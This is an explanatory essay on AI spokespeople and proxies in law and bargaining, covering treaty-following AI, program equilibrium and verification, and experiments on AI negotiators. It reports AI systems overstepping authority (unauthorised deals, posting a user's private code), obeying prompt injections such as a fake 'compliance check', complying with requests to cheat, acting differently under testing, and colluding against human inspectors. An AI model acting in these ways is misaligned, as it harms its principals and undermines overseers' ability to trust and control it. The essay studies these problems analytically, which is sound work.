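Suppose the coastal state has an AI spokesperson but no fisheries treaty with its neighbour. In a video with a valid QR code, the avatar announces, "Until 31 December 2028, our coastguard will not detain our neighbour's boats in the eastern bay." The neighbour's fishermen spend €5 million on equipment for the bay. Three months later, the coastguard detains 12 boats.

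If the foreign minister approved the text, the coastal state is very probably bound. The statement was public, named a place and an end date, and came from an official whose office allows him to commit the state. The form of a declaration doesn't matter, so using an avatar is no different from having an actor read it out. The end date and the €5 million would also make it hard for the state to withdraw the assurance early without a good reason.

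If a press officer wrote and published the text without asking anyone, the neighbour's case is much weaker, even though the video and QR code are the same. A press officer has no power to decide whom the coastguard detains. In the Gulf of Maine dispute between Canada and the United States, which the court decided in 1984, Canada relied on a letter about offshore permits from an official at the US Bureau of Land Management. The judges held that Canada could not treat a technical official's letter as the American government's position on the boundary. They also gave little weight to a brief American silence. The neighbour's case would be stronger if the minister repeated the assurance himself, or if he knew that the neighbour's fishermen were buying equipment because of the video and said nothing for a year.

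In the last possibility, which goes beyond anything Victoria Shi did, the avatar runs on a language model, takes questions live, and makes up the assurance in reply to a journalist. No official has made a declaration, and the Guiding Principles give the power to bind a state only to authorities and "persons". The neighbour could argue that the minister adopted the avatar's answers in advance by announcing that it spoke for his ministry. That would be a good argument against a company, which answers for the appearance of authority it creates, but it would probably fail against a state, because a general announcement about a spokesperson is not a clear and specific promise about boats. The state might still have to answer for harm its software caused, whether or not the software could make promises.

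A change in wording can defeat the claim, no matter who approved the statement. "We hope to avoid detentions in the eastern bay" is not a promise, and "we will shortly stop detaining boats" has the same fault as the Rwandan minister's statement.

Even with the minister's approval, the neighbour may struggle to collect its €5 million. Unlike its avatar, a state has assets and a reputation, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. France refused to take part in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. When France announced a new series of tests in 1995, New Zealand went back to the court and lost, because the new tests were underground and France's 1974 promise covered only atmospheric tests.

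Before anyone buys equipment, the neighbour's ambassador should ask the foreign minister whether the avatar's statement is a commitment by his government, and get the answer in writing. Denmark had only Ihlen's spoken reply, but Ihlen made a note of it, and Norway never denied that he had said it.

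## Treaty-Following AI: can a delegate make a promise credible?

With a written answer from the foreign minister, the neighbour would know that the coastal state is bound, but not whether the coastguard will leave the neighbour's boats alone. A state that breaks such a promise may never have to pay compensation, so the neighbour needs some reason to believe the promise before its fishermen spend €5 million. One old solution is to hand the decision to a delegate who cannot go back on the promise. Two legal scholars have proposed using AI systems as these delegates, which would refuse to break their own government's treaties. Whether that would reassure anyone depends on who can change the system's instructions and whether the other side would notice.

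### Fixed instructions

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. Suppose instead that the buyer is an agent, his board of directors has authorised him to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, he must take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the board gets a lower price by giving up its power to raise the offer.

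This works only if the instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. The furniture maker's €40 ceiling was secret, so it didn't help the company bargain, and it caused a dispute afterwards. If the company had shown the supplier a ceiling that nobody could raise that week, the supplier would have had to choose between €40 and no order. The tactic is risky, though, because if the supplier had already bound itself to take no less than €45, there would be no sale, even if both sides would have preferred one.

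People can also negotiate their way out of a commitment. In another of Schelling's examples, the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, and the seller offers the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. According to *Commitments with Third Parties*, hiring an agent under a public, irrevocable contract helps the principal only if the principal can cut off contact with the agent or keep the agent away from the opponent. If all three can keep talking, the principal does no better than it would alone. A principal that cut off contact with its AI proxy to get a better price would lose the important ability to correct the proxy's mistakes.

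Delegates are particularly useful for making threats credible. Schelling suggests handing a threat to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the resulting losses. Promises need different support. He notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations, because a company that nobody can sue will struggle to borrow money or make contracts. A contractor with no assets may likewise be unable to strike a bargain. An AI proxy is in the same position, so its promise is only as credible as its instructions or the principal behind it.

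### Instructions that change in secret

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that in the basic case an agent's contract cannot commit the principal if the other side cannot see it. Suppose the buyer announces a limit of $16,000, but the seller insists on $18,000. The buyer would rather pay that than lose a house worth $20,000 to him, so he does best to tell his agent privately to accept. The seller can work this out, and so ignores the announcement.

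Katz thought secret contracts could sometimes be useful. His basic case, where they are useless, assumes that principal and agent have the same preferences about money and effort, and that everyone knows a contract exists that solves the usual problems of employing someone. He thought these conditions usually wouldn't hold. For instance, an employer might pay a cautious agent in a way that limits the agent's risk, and this might also make him a tougher bargainer. A seller who knew how such agents are usually paid could then expect toughness without reading the contract.

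An AI proxy needs no wages and does not dislike effort, so its principal lacks this accidental source of credibility. The principal can also rewrite the proxy's instructions in seconds without telling anyone. Katz's objection is therefore stronger for software than for the human agents he had in mind.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) removes the secrecy by using the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. Two programs can therefore read each other's instructions before either acts.

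Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to keep their AI systems out of the other's power grid. The table shows the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which self-interest leaves both sides worse off. If B restrains, A gets 5 by breaching and only 3 by restraining. If B breaches, A gets 1 by breaching and 0 by restraining. Breaching is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both breach and get 1 each.

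Suppose each state submits a program to act for it, and both choose the same one: "Restrain if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise breach." The programs match, so both restrain and each state gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program detects the difference and breaches, which leaves B with 1 at most. Neither state can gain by changing only its own program, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It requires neither a court nor repeated dealings between the states.

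He also proved, more generally, that programs of this type can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In this game that minimum is 1, so even very unequal bargains can be stable. For example, the shared program could have B always restrain and A breach half the time, at random. A would average 4 and B only 1.5, but B would still do worse by submitting a different program.

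The exact match is also fragile. If B's engineers add one stray comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both states get 1. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that doesn't need an exact match. With a small probability, such as 5 per cent, it restrains without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act towards it and does the same. Two such programs always restrain, after 20 rounds of simulation on average. Against a state that always breaches, the program still restrains 5 per cent of the time, so that state averages 1.2, far less than the 3 it could have had.

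Other programs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will show restraint, and breach if they cannot find one. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind by computer and then studied programs that get only partial information about each other. With no information, both programs breach, as in the ordinary game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible.

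A large AI model is much harder to read than these short programs, and nobody can work out from its billions of numerical settings how it will act in a crisis. But Tennenholtz's program only checks whether two files are the same, and two governments could do that with a model that neither fully understands. They would also have to compare the model's instructions and the tools it can use, since changing either can make the same model behave very differently.

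### Swapping the program

All this assumes that each state really runs the program it showed. Suppose B shows A the matching program and then secretly replaces it with one that breaches. A's program restrains, and B gets 5. Let *d* be the probability that A later detects the swap, and *L* the penalty that B then suffers. B can expect 5 − *dL* from cheating and 3 from keeping faith, so it keeps faith when:

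3 ≥ 5 − *dL*, or *dL* ≥ 2

If A is certain to detect the swap, a penalty of 2 is enough. If A has a one in four chance of detecting it, the penalty must be 8, and if the chance is one in twenty, the penalty must be 40.

*L* includes only what B itself loses. Suppose A catches B every time, but B just deletes the system that cheated, apologises and installs a new copy. The penalty falls entirely on an expendable proxy, so *L* is zero. B still gets 5 by cheating, and better detection makes no difference.

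B might lose future cooperation instead. Each year of mutual breach leaves it 2 worse off than mutual restraint, so if A refuses to cooperate for four years after catching B, *L* is 8 (ignoring any discounting of later losses). B has a reason to blame the software, because A may forgive an accident sooner than a breach B ordered. Deposits and similar arrangements can penalize the principal directly.

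Discovering the swap before the two states act helps more than proving it later, because A can then breach too, leaving B with only 1. If *d* is the probability of early discovery, B's expected payoff from cheating is 5 − 4*d*, so an even chance of discovery is enough to deter B without any penalty.

### What the AI would refuse to do

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that states use AI systems that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty, called an "AI-guiding treaty". Such a treaty might forbid AI systems from attacking another country's critical infrastructure, supporting a coup or conducting AI research too fast for people to control. It might also require a leading AI power to share some of its gains.

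The proposal adapts an earlier one for AI systems that obey domestic law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that such legal limits on AI matter most for governments. Immunity from lawsuits and the prospect of pardons already weaken the penalties for official wrongdoing, and prison and disgrace do not deter software. In the game, *L* is low, so it makes sense to prevent the breach.

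Maas and Olasunkanmi are especially worried about AI "henchmen", systems that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law. A henchman might break a treaty without orders because it calculates that its government would benefit. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and might assume it had. Even an honest government would then struggle to make a believable promise, because it could not show that its AI systems would keep it.

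The authors sketch how a treaty-following system could decide what to do. Suppose A and B agree that their AI systems will not attack each other's power grids or prepare to do so. An intelligence officer in B then tells a system to map the control network of A's grid. The system would go through roughly these steps:

1. It notices that the task may conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the clause on preparation and considers what "prepare" could mean.
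3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the mapping is to be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows, say 5 per cent.
5. If the estimate is 30 per cent, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. If the estimate is 2 per cent, it can go ahead.

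A full legal analysis of every action would be slow and expensive, so the authors suggest that the system could save it for doubtful cases, much as people usually obey the law without consulting a lawyer.

After a government makes an ordinary promise, its officials can still weigh the benefits of a breach against the harms and decide whether to keep the promise. A treaty-following system is supposed to check only whether an action is lawful. If it obeyed merely because a breach would harm its government, it would still be what *Treaty-Following AI* calls a henchman. The limits on the system could even come from an agreement that does not legally bind the states, as long as their AI systems treat it as binding.

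Ihlen's promise about Greenland lasted until a later Norwegian government decided to occupy part of the island. Under this proposal, a new government that wanted to break a promise would also have to change its software, but nothing in the software would stop the government from doing so. The promise not to attack the grid has become an ordinary promise to keep running a particular system and no other, subject to the same condition that *dL* be at least 2. The proposal's advantage is that other states may find it easier to check a system than to check what thousands of officials intend.

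### Who interprets the treaty

Each state's AI system would interpret the treaty to guide its own conduct, but its reading would not bind other states. Interpretation usually starts with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which interpreters must give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since. The Convention does not expressly require the interpreter to be human.

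A government's lawyers often look for a defensible reading that favours their client, even if a neutral judge might choose another. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would use AI systems that ignored their interests entirely. B's system might therefore classify mapping the grid as mere research, while A's classifies it as preparation for an attack. Maas and Olasunkanmi would tolerate small differences in interpretation, but a difference over what counts as preparing an attack would defeat the treaty's purpose.

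If past practice helps determine what a treaty means, a government could also tamper with the evidence by flooding the internet with false accounts of that practice for AI systems to absorb. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the Pravda network, which published up to 10,000 pro-Russian propaganda articles a day, apparently to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. A treaty could limit the danger by requiring AI systems to rely only on authenticated records.

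The better answer in *Treaty-Following AI* is to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up a human tribunal whose rulings the AI systems must follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance. If A and B had asked it whether mapping a control network counts as preparation, both systems would give the same answer. Governments may not want to give a tribunal that much influence over their intelligence work, but without one, each state's own software would determine what that state had promised.

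### How other states would check

The proposal removes one problem of verification and creates another. A no longer has to find out whether B's officials have ordered an attack, but it does have to find out whether B really runs the approved system everywhere. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention several methods:

- Inspectors could confirm that the model in a data centre is identical to the approved one.
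- Energy use could reveal computation that does not appear in the system's recorded reasoning.
- Every system could have to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of its legal judgments with those of an independent AI system.

The first method is closest to Tennenholtz's comparison of files and may expose fewer secrets than reading a government's orders. It works only for data centres that A knows about. B could hide one, or use a private company's AI system and deny any connection with it. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that large data centres are hard to conceal because they use so much power. But B may need only a small one, since running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training the model.

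Some breaches are also easier to spot than others. If B promised to transfer technology every March and nothing arrives, A will soon know. If A's grid fails after a cyberattack, A may not know who was responsible and may accuse the wrong state. Suppose a guilty state faces the penalty *L* with probability *d*, and an innocent one with probability *f*. B then has reason to comply only if (*d* − *f*)*L* is at least 2. With *d* at 50 per cent and *f* at 10 per cent, the penalty has to be at least 5, compared with 4 if A never penalised an innocent state. If A is equally likely to blame B whether or not B is guilty, no penalty can deter B.

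An AI inspector might also collude with the system it inspects. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems that know a lot about each other will collude against their human supervisors. They mention reports on the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Some of those systems ended their own runs to get information for others. States would be wise to have people check some of the samples and to use an inspecting system unrelated to the one it inspects.

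### Weaknesses and objections

Maas and Olasunkanmi wrote in December 2025 that AI systems were "still too brittle, unreliable, and technically limited" for direct use of their proposal. Legal ability was already less of an obstacle. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, although their legal analysis was weaker than their structure.

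It is harder to ensure that an AI reports its reasoning honestly. "Treaty-Following AI" describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that come from what states do and accept as law. The models described the correct method, which is to look for evidence of state practice, but had instead searched the literature generally and used sources such as reports by non-profit organisations. A treaty-following system could likewise produce a respectable legal argument that played no part in its decision.

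Better models do not necessarily solve this, because a more skilful legal reasoner can also write a more convincing excuse. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that flawed arguments might become impossible to detect. It suggests that states could instead test the systems on many cases until both sides are satisfied with the answers. People often assess judges this way, since nobody can read their thoughts either. But some AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which judges usually do not.

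A group of systems could also divide a forbidden task into parts that each look lawful. For example, one could map a power grid, another could write software that can switch off a substation, and a third could deliver the software. A treaty can forbid contributing to such a plan, but a system can apply that rule only if it has information about what the others are doing.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) include Treaty-Following AI in a survey of legal definitions that they think misunderstand the technology. They object to treating a model's word-by-word predictions as deliberation, and argue that control lies in the system's instructions, its permissions and the code around it. On this view, A should worry less about how B's system interprets the treaty and more about whether it has the passwords and network access to reach A's grid.

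This is good advice for anything a treaty can ban outright, because inspectors can check a list of permissions more easily than a chain of legal reasoning. Maas and Olasunkanmi also include tools and surrounding software in their definition of a treaty-following system, so the two approaches are compatible. But treaties contain many distinctions that permissions alone cannot capture, such as the difference between mapping a network to defend it and mapping it to attack it.

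Governments may object to such strict enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. A state may sign a treaty because it expects some leeway in an emergency, and might refuse one that its own software would apply to the letter. The parties could let the systems accept more legal risk, but each concession gives B more room to excuse a breach. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgment as possible in a threat that has to be believed, and the same is true of a promise.

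No sensible government would give up the power to switch off a dangerous system, and it does not have to if the treaty only forbids certain acts, because a system that is off cannot commit them. A and B could therefore agree that each may shut its system down at any time but must give notice before changing it or starting another. This does not work for a promise to do something, such as sharing technology, because B could break that promise by turning the system off.

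### When a state answers for its AI

An AI spokesperson probably cannot commit a state to a treaty, because the rules on full powers are written for human representatives. Separate rules govern who is responsible when a state breaks its obligations. The International Law Commission set them out in its 2001 Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept them as a statement of customary law. The table shows how the main articles might apply to AI.

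| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state organ, such as the navy or a ministry | The coastguard's AI system orders a patrol to detain the neighbour's boats |
| 5 | An entity that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A private port company with power to inspect ships lets its AI system seize a cargo |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A ministry directs a contractor's AI system during a cyberattack |
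| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A minister defends a private AI system's attack and orders it to continue |

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs and for entities with governmental authority even when they exceed their powers or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. The rule for treaties is almost the reverse, since an unauthorised person's signature has no effect unless the state confirms it. If the coastguard had told its AI system to leave the boats alone and the system ordered their detention anyway, the coastal state would probably still be responsible for the detention, even though it could disown a promise the system had no power to make.

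These rules do not generally depend on what anyone intended, though a particular obligation can require fault. The Singapore judges had to examine what B2C2's programmer knew, but an international court could hold the coastal state responsible without asking whether anyone foresaw the error.

The main legal doubt comes from the Commission's own commentary, which requires any act of a state to include "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some scholars conclude that the conduct of a fully autonomous system cannot count as an act of the state. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the commentary requires only some human action, which people supply when they choose, configure and instruct these systems. They have the better argument where an official body runs the software, since the coastguard is an organ of the state whatever equipment it uses. They accept, though, that their approach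 would require the law to develop somewhat.

"Treaty-Following AI" also argues that an AI system can count as a state organ in practice if it depends completely on the state, or that its conduct can be attributable because the state controls it. Both tests come from Nicaragua v. United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their violations of the laws of war, because the evidence did not show that it controlled the operations in which they occurred. According to the paper, the case for attribution is stronger for an AI system on a government's servers, because the system stops when the government cuts the power, whereas the contras could act without American permission.

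This argument is in some tension with the paper's concern about henchmen that act without orders. *Treaty-Following AI* answers that a state controls people mainly by threatening them with consequences, whereas it can interrupt software directly. That distinction is fair if someone is watching, but a cyberattack that lasts four seconds may be over before anyone can interrupt it.

The rules are weaker for private systems. A state is not normally responsible for what a company on its territory does, but it must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other states. If B's government ignores warnings that a local company's AI system is probing A's grid, it may be responsible for failing to act. If it had reasonable safeguards and received no warning, A may have no claim against B.

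Maas and Olasunkanmi reject making AI systems legal persons in international law. A separate legal person would shield the state from responsibility for a breach, giving the state less reason to prevent one. They prefer a treaty clause that makes each party answerable for every AI system under its jurisdiction or control. This would make it harder for B to leave *L* at zero by blaming its software. A could demand compensation or, within limits, suspend some of its own obligations to B. A would still have to prove that the system was B's, which is much easier when a coastguard ship has detained twelve boats than when a power grid has failed overnight.

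## Experiments: what AI negotiators agree to and whom people blame

The timber supplier could not see the furniture maker's price ceiling, and a government whose power grid fails overnight may never see the instructions of the software that attacked it. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the instructions themselves, letting AI proxies bargain, and comparing the deals with what the principals allowed. In their experiments, proxies exceeded their authority often enough to matter, usually in ways a counterparty could not have detected. In other experiments, people who delegated an unpopular decision often escaped much of the blame, but none of these experiments involved a company whose AI broke a promise.

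### A market run by proxies

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most realistic of these experiments, which took place among the company's staff in San Francisco. In December 2025 Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their proxies to bargain. The proxies then traded for a week on the office messaging system, and employees could not approve or stop any deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and revealed only afterwards which one counted.

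In that version the proxies made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met and handed over the goods. One lent a colleague her dog for a day, as her proxy had offered. Anthropic does not mention anyone refusing, but the employees had little reason to. Each got $100 to trade with, and Anthropic settled the accounts by adjusting their gift card payouts, so no buyer could fail to pay. The median price across the four versions was $12, and the other party was always a colleague. The results are weak evidence of what a dealership would do if keeping its chatbot's promise cost it $7,000.

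One proxy bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would have been unlikely to do this himself, but the seller could not have known that, and an unwise purchase within a proxy's authority still binds the principal. In the talks over the dog, a proxy wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. That was untrue but harmless. If a proxy had falsely said that the snowboard had new bindings, the buyer would probably not have found out until meeting the seller.

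In two of the four versions, Anthropic randomly gave about half the employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, while the others kept Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38. Telling a proxy to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker model apparently did not notice their disadvantage. Even if they had, courts would not normally release them from the deals, because a contract can bind someone who got a poor price.

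American statutes have long accepted contracts between two programs, so Anthropic overstates the gap when it writes that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". The law is much less settled on what happens when a proxy does something its principal did not allow.

### How often proxies exceed their authority

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how often AI negotiators break their limits. It had nine models haggle with one another over 50 products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each buyer had a budget it must not exceed, and each seller had a cost it must not go below. Buyers broke their limit in 0.36 to 11.76 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and sellers in 0.31 to 7.91 per cent. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the circumstances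 are more instructive. Buyers overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, and sometimes it was so low that the proxy should have walked away.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 newer models that anyone can download. Each negotiated for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, hospital bills and rental deposits, against a counterparty that followed a fixed script. The principal set two limits. For example, a proxy seeking a credit on an internet bill might be free to accept $165 or more, have to ask the principal about an offer of at least $145 but less than $165, and have to refuse anything lower.

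Depending on the model, proxies accepted an offer without the required approval or shared a protected document without permission in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations. They agreed to terms below the principal's lower limit in 1 to 26 per cent. When the principal tightened that limit partway through a negotiation, 13 per cent of the agreements that followed met only the old limit.

Liu found that 48 per cent of all agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, a figure that includes cases in which the proxy only revealed private information. Such a disclosure may give the principal good reason to complain about the software, but usually not to back out of the deal, so the lower figures are more relevant to whether the agreement binds.

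A counterparty could not have seen most of these breaches, because the limits were private. Suppose the furniture maker cuts its proxy's ceiling from €40 to €35 at noon, and an hour later the proxy accepts a price of €38 from a supplier it has been bargaining with all morning. The supplier has no sign that anything has changed. If agency rules apply, the proxy's apparent authority may well have outlasted its actual authority, in which case the furniture maker would owe €38.

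Liu left out the strongest commercial models and ran the others with little or no step-by-step reasoning. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a wider range of work, from office tasks to travel and finance. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an AI system had gone beyond its instructions. The models could complete every task without overstepping, but nothing blocked them from going beyond their instructions.

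The models overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate was 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration and 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. The researchers built the tasks around known failures, so these rates don't estimate how often models overstep in everyday work. Few of the tasks resemble a negotiation, but one comes close to the problem of AI spokespeople. In it, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the system to consult an online forum. The system finds the right fix, but it also posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum through the user's own account, so other members would have no reason to doubt that the user wrote the post.

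Models overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 per cent of the rest. This doesn't prove that consulting the user prevents overstepping, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Liu got a clearer result by adding ordinary code that checked a proxy's binding steps. The check removed nearly all unauthorised agreements in the one model Liu tested.

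*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation multiplies systematic errors as well as savings. A company with as many suppliers as Walmart, about 100,000, would have 2,000 unauthorised deals to honour or dispute if its proxy exceeded its authority in just 2 per cent of negotiations.

### Bad deals that the counterparty brings about

A counterparty can easily see a proxy's failure when it caused that failure itself. In some of Liu's negotiations, the counterparty hid an instruction to the proxy inside an ordinary message (prompt injection). One message contained a fake "compliance check" asking for the customer's passport number and home address, and the proxy supplied both. Models followed such instructions in 5 to 57 per cent of the negotiations that contained them. False deadlines and invented legal limits had little effect.

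A business that obtains an acceptance this way could not claim that it reasonably believed the customer wanted the deal. It is in a worse position than the shopper who spent an hour talking a British shop's chatbot into an 80 per cent discount, because it wrote the acceptance itself. But the customer may struggle to discover how the acceptance was obtained, since he may see only the final terms.

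Proxies also revealed their principals' limits in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. Even the model with the best overall results told an internet company that its client would settle for a $165 credit, and then that she would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145. The company gave her $145. Liu also wrote a simple rule-based negotiator that captured 70 per cent of the available gain on average, but none of it when Liu added one sentence revealing its limit. That is close to a worst case, because the scripted counterparty always exploited the information, while today's AI negotiators often fail to.

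Disclosing the limit would have weakened the furniture maker's bargaining position but strengthened its legal defence. If its proxy had told the timber supplier that it could never pay more than €40, the supplier would probably have got €40, but could not have relied on an acceptance at €55.

Zhu and colleagues found that some AI buyers paid more than the retail price, even though both sides knew that price. In the conversations they examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the buyer's budget and the buyer revealed it. The seller could see that the customer was overpaying, but that alone would not normally undo the sale, because a customer may be willing to pay more.

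A business can win over an AI proxy by answering quickly as well as by persuading it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI. Each customer's proxy had to find the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met all of the customer's requirements. A $10 meal without the outdoor seating the customer had asked for counted as $10 wasted. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. A restaurant could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by making a better offer, and its quick answer would not release the customer from the deal.

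Other businesses in the simulation cheated, for instance by falsely claiming to be listed in the Michelin restaurant guide or by putting fake system instructions in their descriptions. Some models, including GPT-4o, often sent all their payments to a business that used fake instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A customer can generally cancel a contract that a business obtained by lying, but he will probably have eaten the meal before he learns that the restaurant was never in the guide.

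Researchers have mostly measured the losses that proxies cause their own principals. None of these negotiation experiments reports how often a proxy promised something its principal could not or would not deliver, the problem that Giacomelli and Mack both complained about. Liu designed a test for false claims to the counterparty but has not yet published results.

### Whom people punish for a delegated decision

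Principals gain more from using an expendable proxy if other people blame the proxy for what it does. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this kind of blame among students in Zurich, who played in groups of four for points worth about $2.40 each. Player A could divide 20 points equally, or take 9, give 9 to player B and leave the other two players with 1 each. A could also let B decide. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair division 40 per cent of the time.

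The table shows how many points A and B lost on average after an unfair division.

| Who chose the unfair division | Points A lost | Points B lost |
|---|---|---|
| A, who could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A, who could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B reduced A's punishment by 69 per cent, and delegating to the die reduced it by 36 per cent. An A who chose the unfair division directly kept 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points on average. About 40 per cent of Bs chose unfairly, so an A who delegated could expect:

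0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93

This was also better than the 4.80 points that A could expect from dividing fairly. Many students seem to have worked this out, since 56 per cent of As delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. When other students played ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and the victims kept punishing mainly B.

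An AI proxy makes choices, as B did, but like the die it has no earnings to lose. Angry customers cannot take points from a chatbot, and the experiment does not show whether they would punish the company instead or punish no one. If they punished no one, the penalty *L* that is supposed to keep a principal honest would shrink.

A also gave up control by delegating, since most Bs divided the points fairly. A company that writes its proxy's instructions keeps much more control. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people can shift blame even onto someone who has no fair option. The intermediary could choose only between two unfair divisions, but players who acted through the intermediary still received less punishment and earned more than those who chose an unfair division directly. A chatbot that can only offer terms its company has already chosen is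 in much the same position as this intermediary.

Using a messenger can backfire, however. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* (2018), either the decision maker or a spokesperson told people how much money they would receive. When the division was unfair and there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more if the spokesperson delivered the news. According to the abstract, spokespeople were more likely to express regret, while decision makers were more likely to call the division necessary, and recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. Chatbots apologise readily, as Olivia did for the hole in Mack's ceiling, so a company that sends bad news through one may make its customers angrier.

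All these intermediaries, apart from the die, were people. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, compared decisions that two people made together with decisions that a person shared with a machine, and found no difference in perceived responsibility or guilt. This suggests that sharing a decision with a machine does not automatically ease anyone's conscience, but the study did not measure how victims would react. Whether customers blame a company less when its AI breaks a promise is still unknown. Journalists held BMW Toronto to account for Quinn's offer, but one case with a sympathetic customer is weak evidence.

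### Asking a machine to cheat

People also avoid cheating because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that a machine can weaken this restraint by letting people ask for a dishonest result without spelling it out. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. The true total was 35, so someone who reported ten sixes made 60 cents instead of 35.

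When people reported dice rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent when they wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each number, and to about half when they chose example data to train it. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The machines were simple programs, so the differences came from how people gave their instructions.

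A sales manager could do something similar by telling a proxy to close as many deals as possible and letting it decide what to promise. A customer would then struggle to prove that anyone intended a false promise. That would be a serious obstacle under the majority's test in Quoine, which depends on what the programmer knew, but a smaller one for a customer like Moffatt, who only had to show carelessness.

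The researchers then had people write instructions in plain language for human helpers and for AI models. In the die game, people asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of income and humans 85.0 per cent. The helpers differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent.

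A human salesperson may refuse to promise a delivery date that she knows the company will miss. Her refusal protects customers who never hear about it, and they lose that protection if an obedient proxy replaces her. The most effective remedy in the experiments was an explicit ban on false reports at the end of the user's instructions, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

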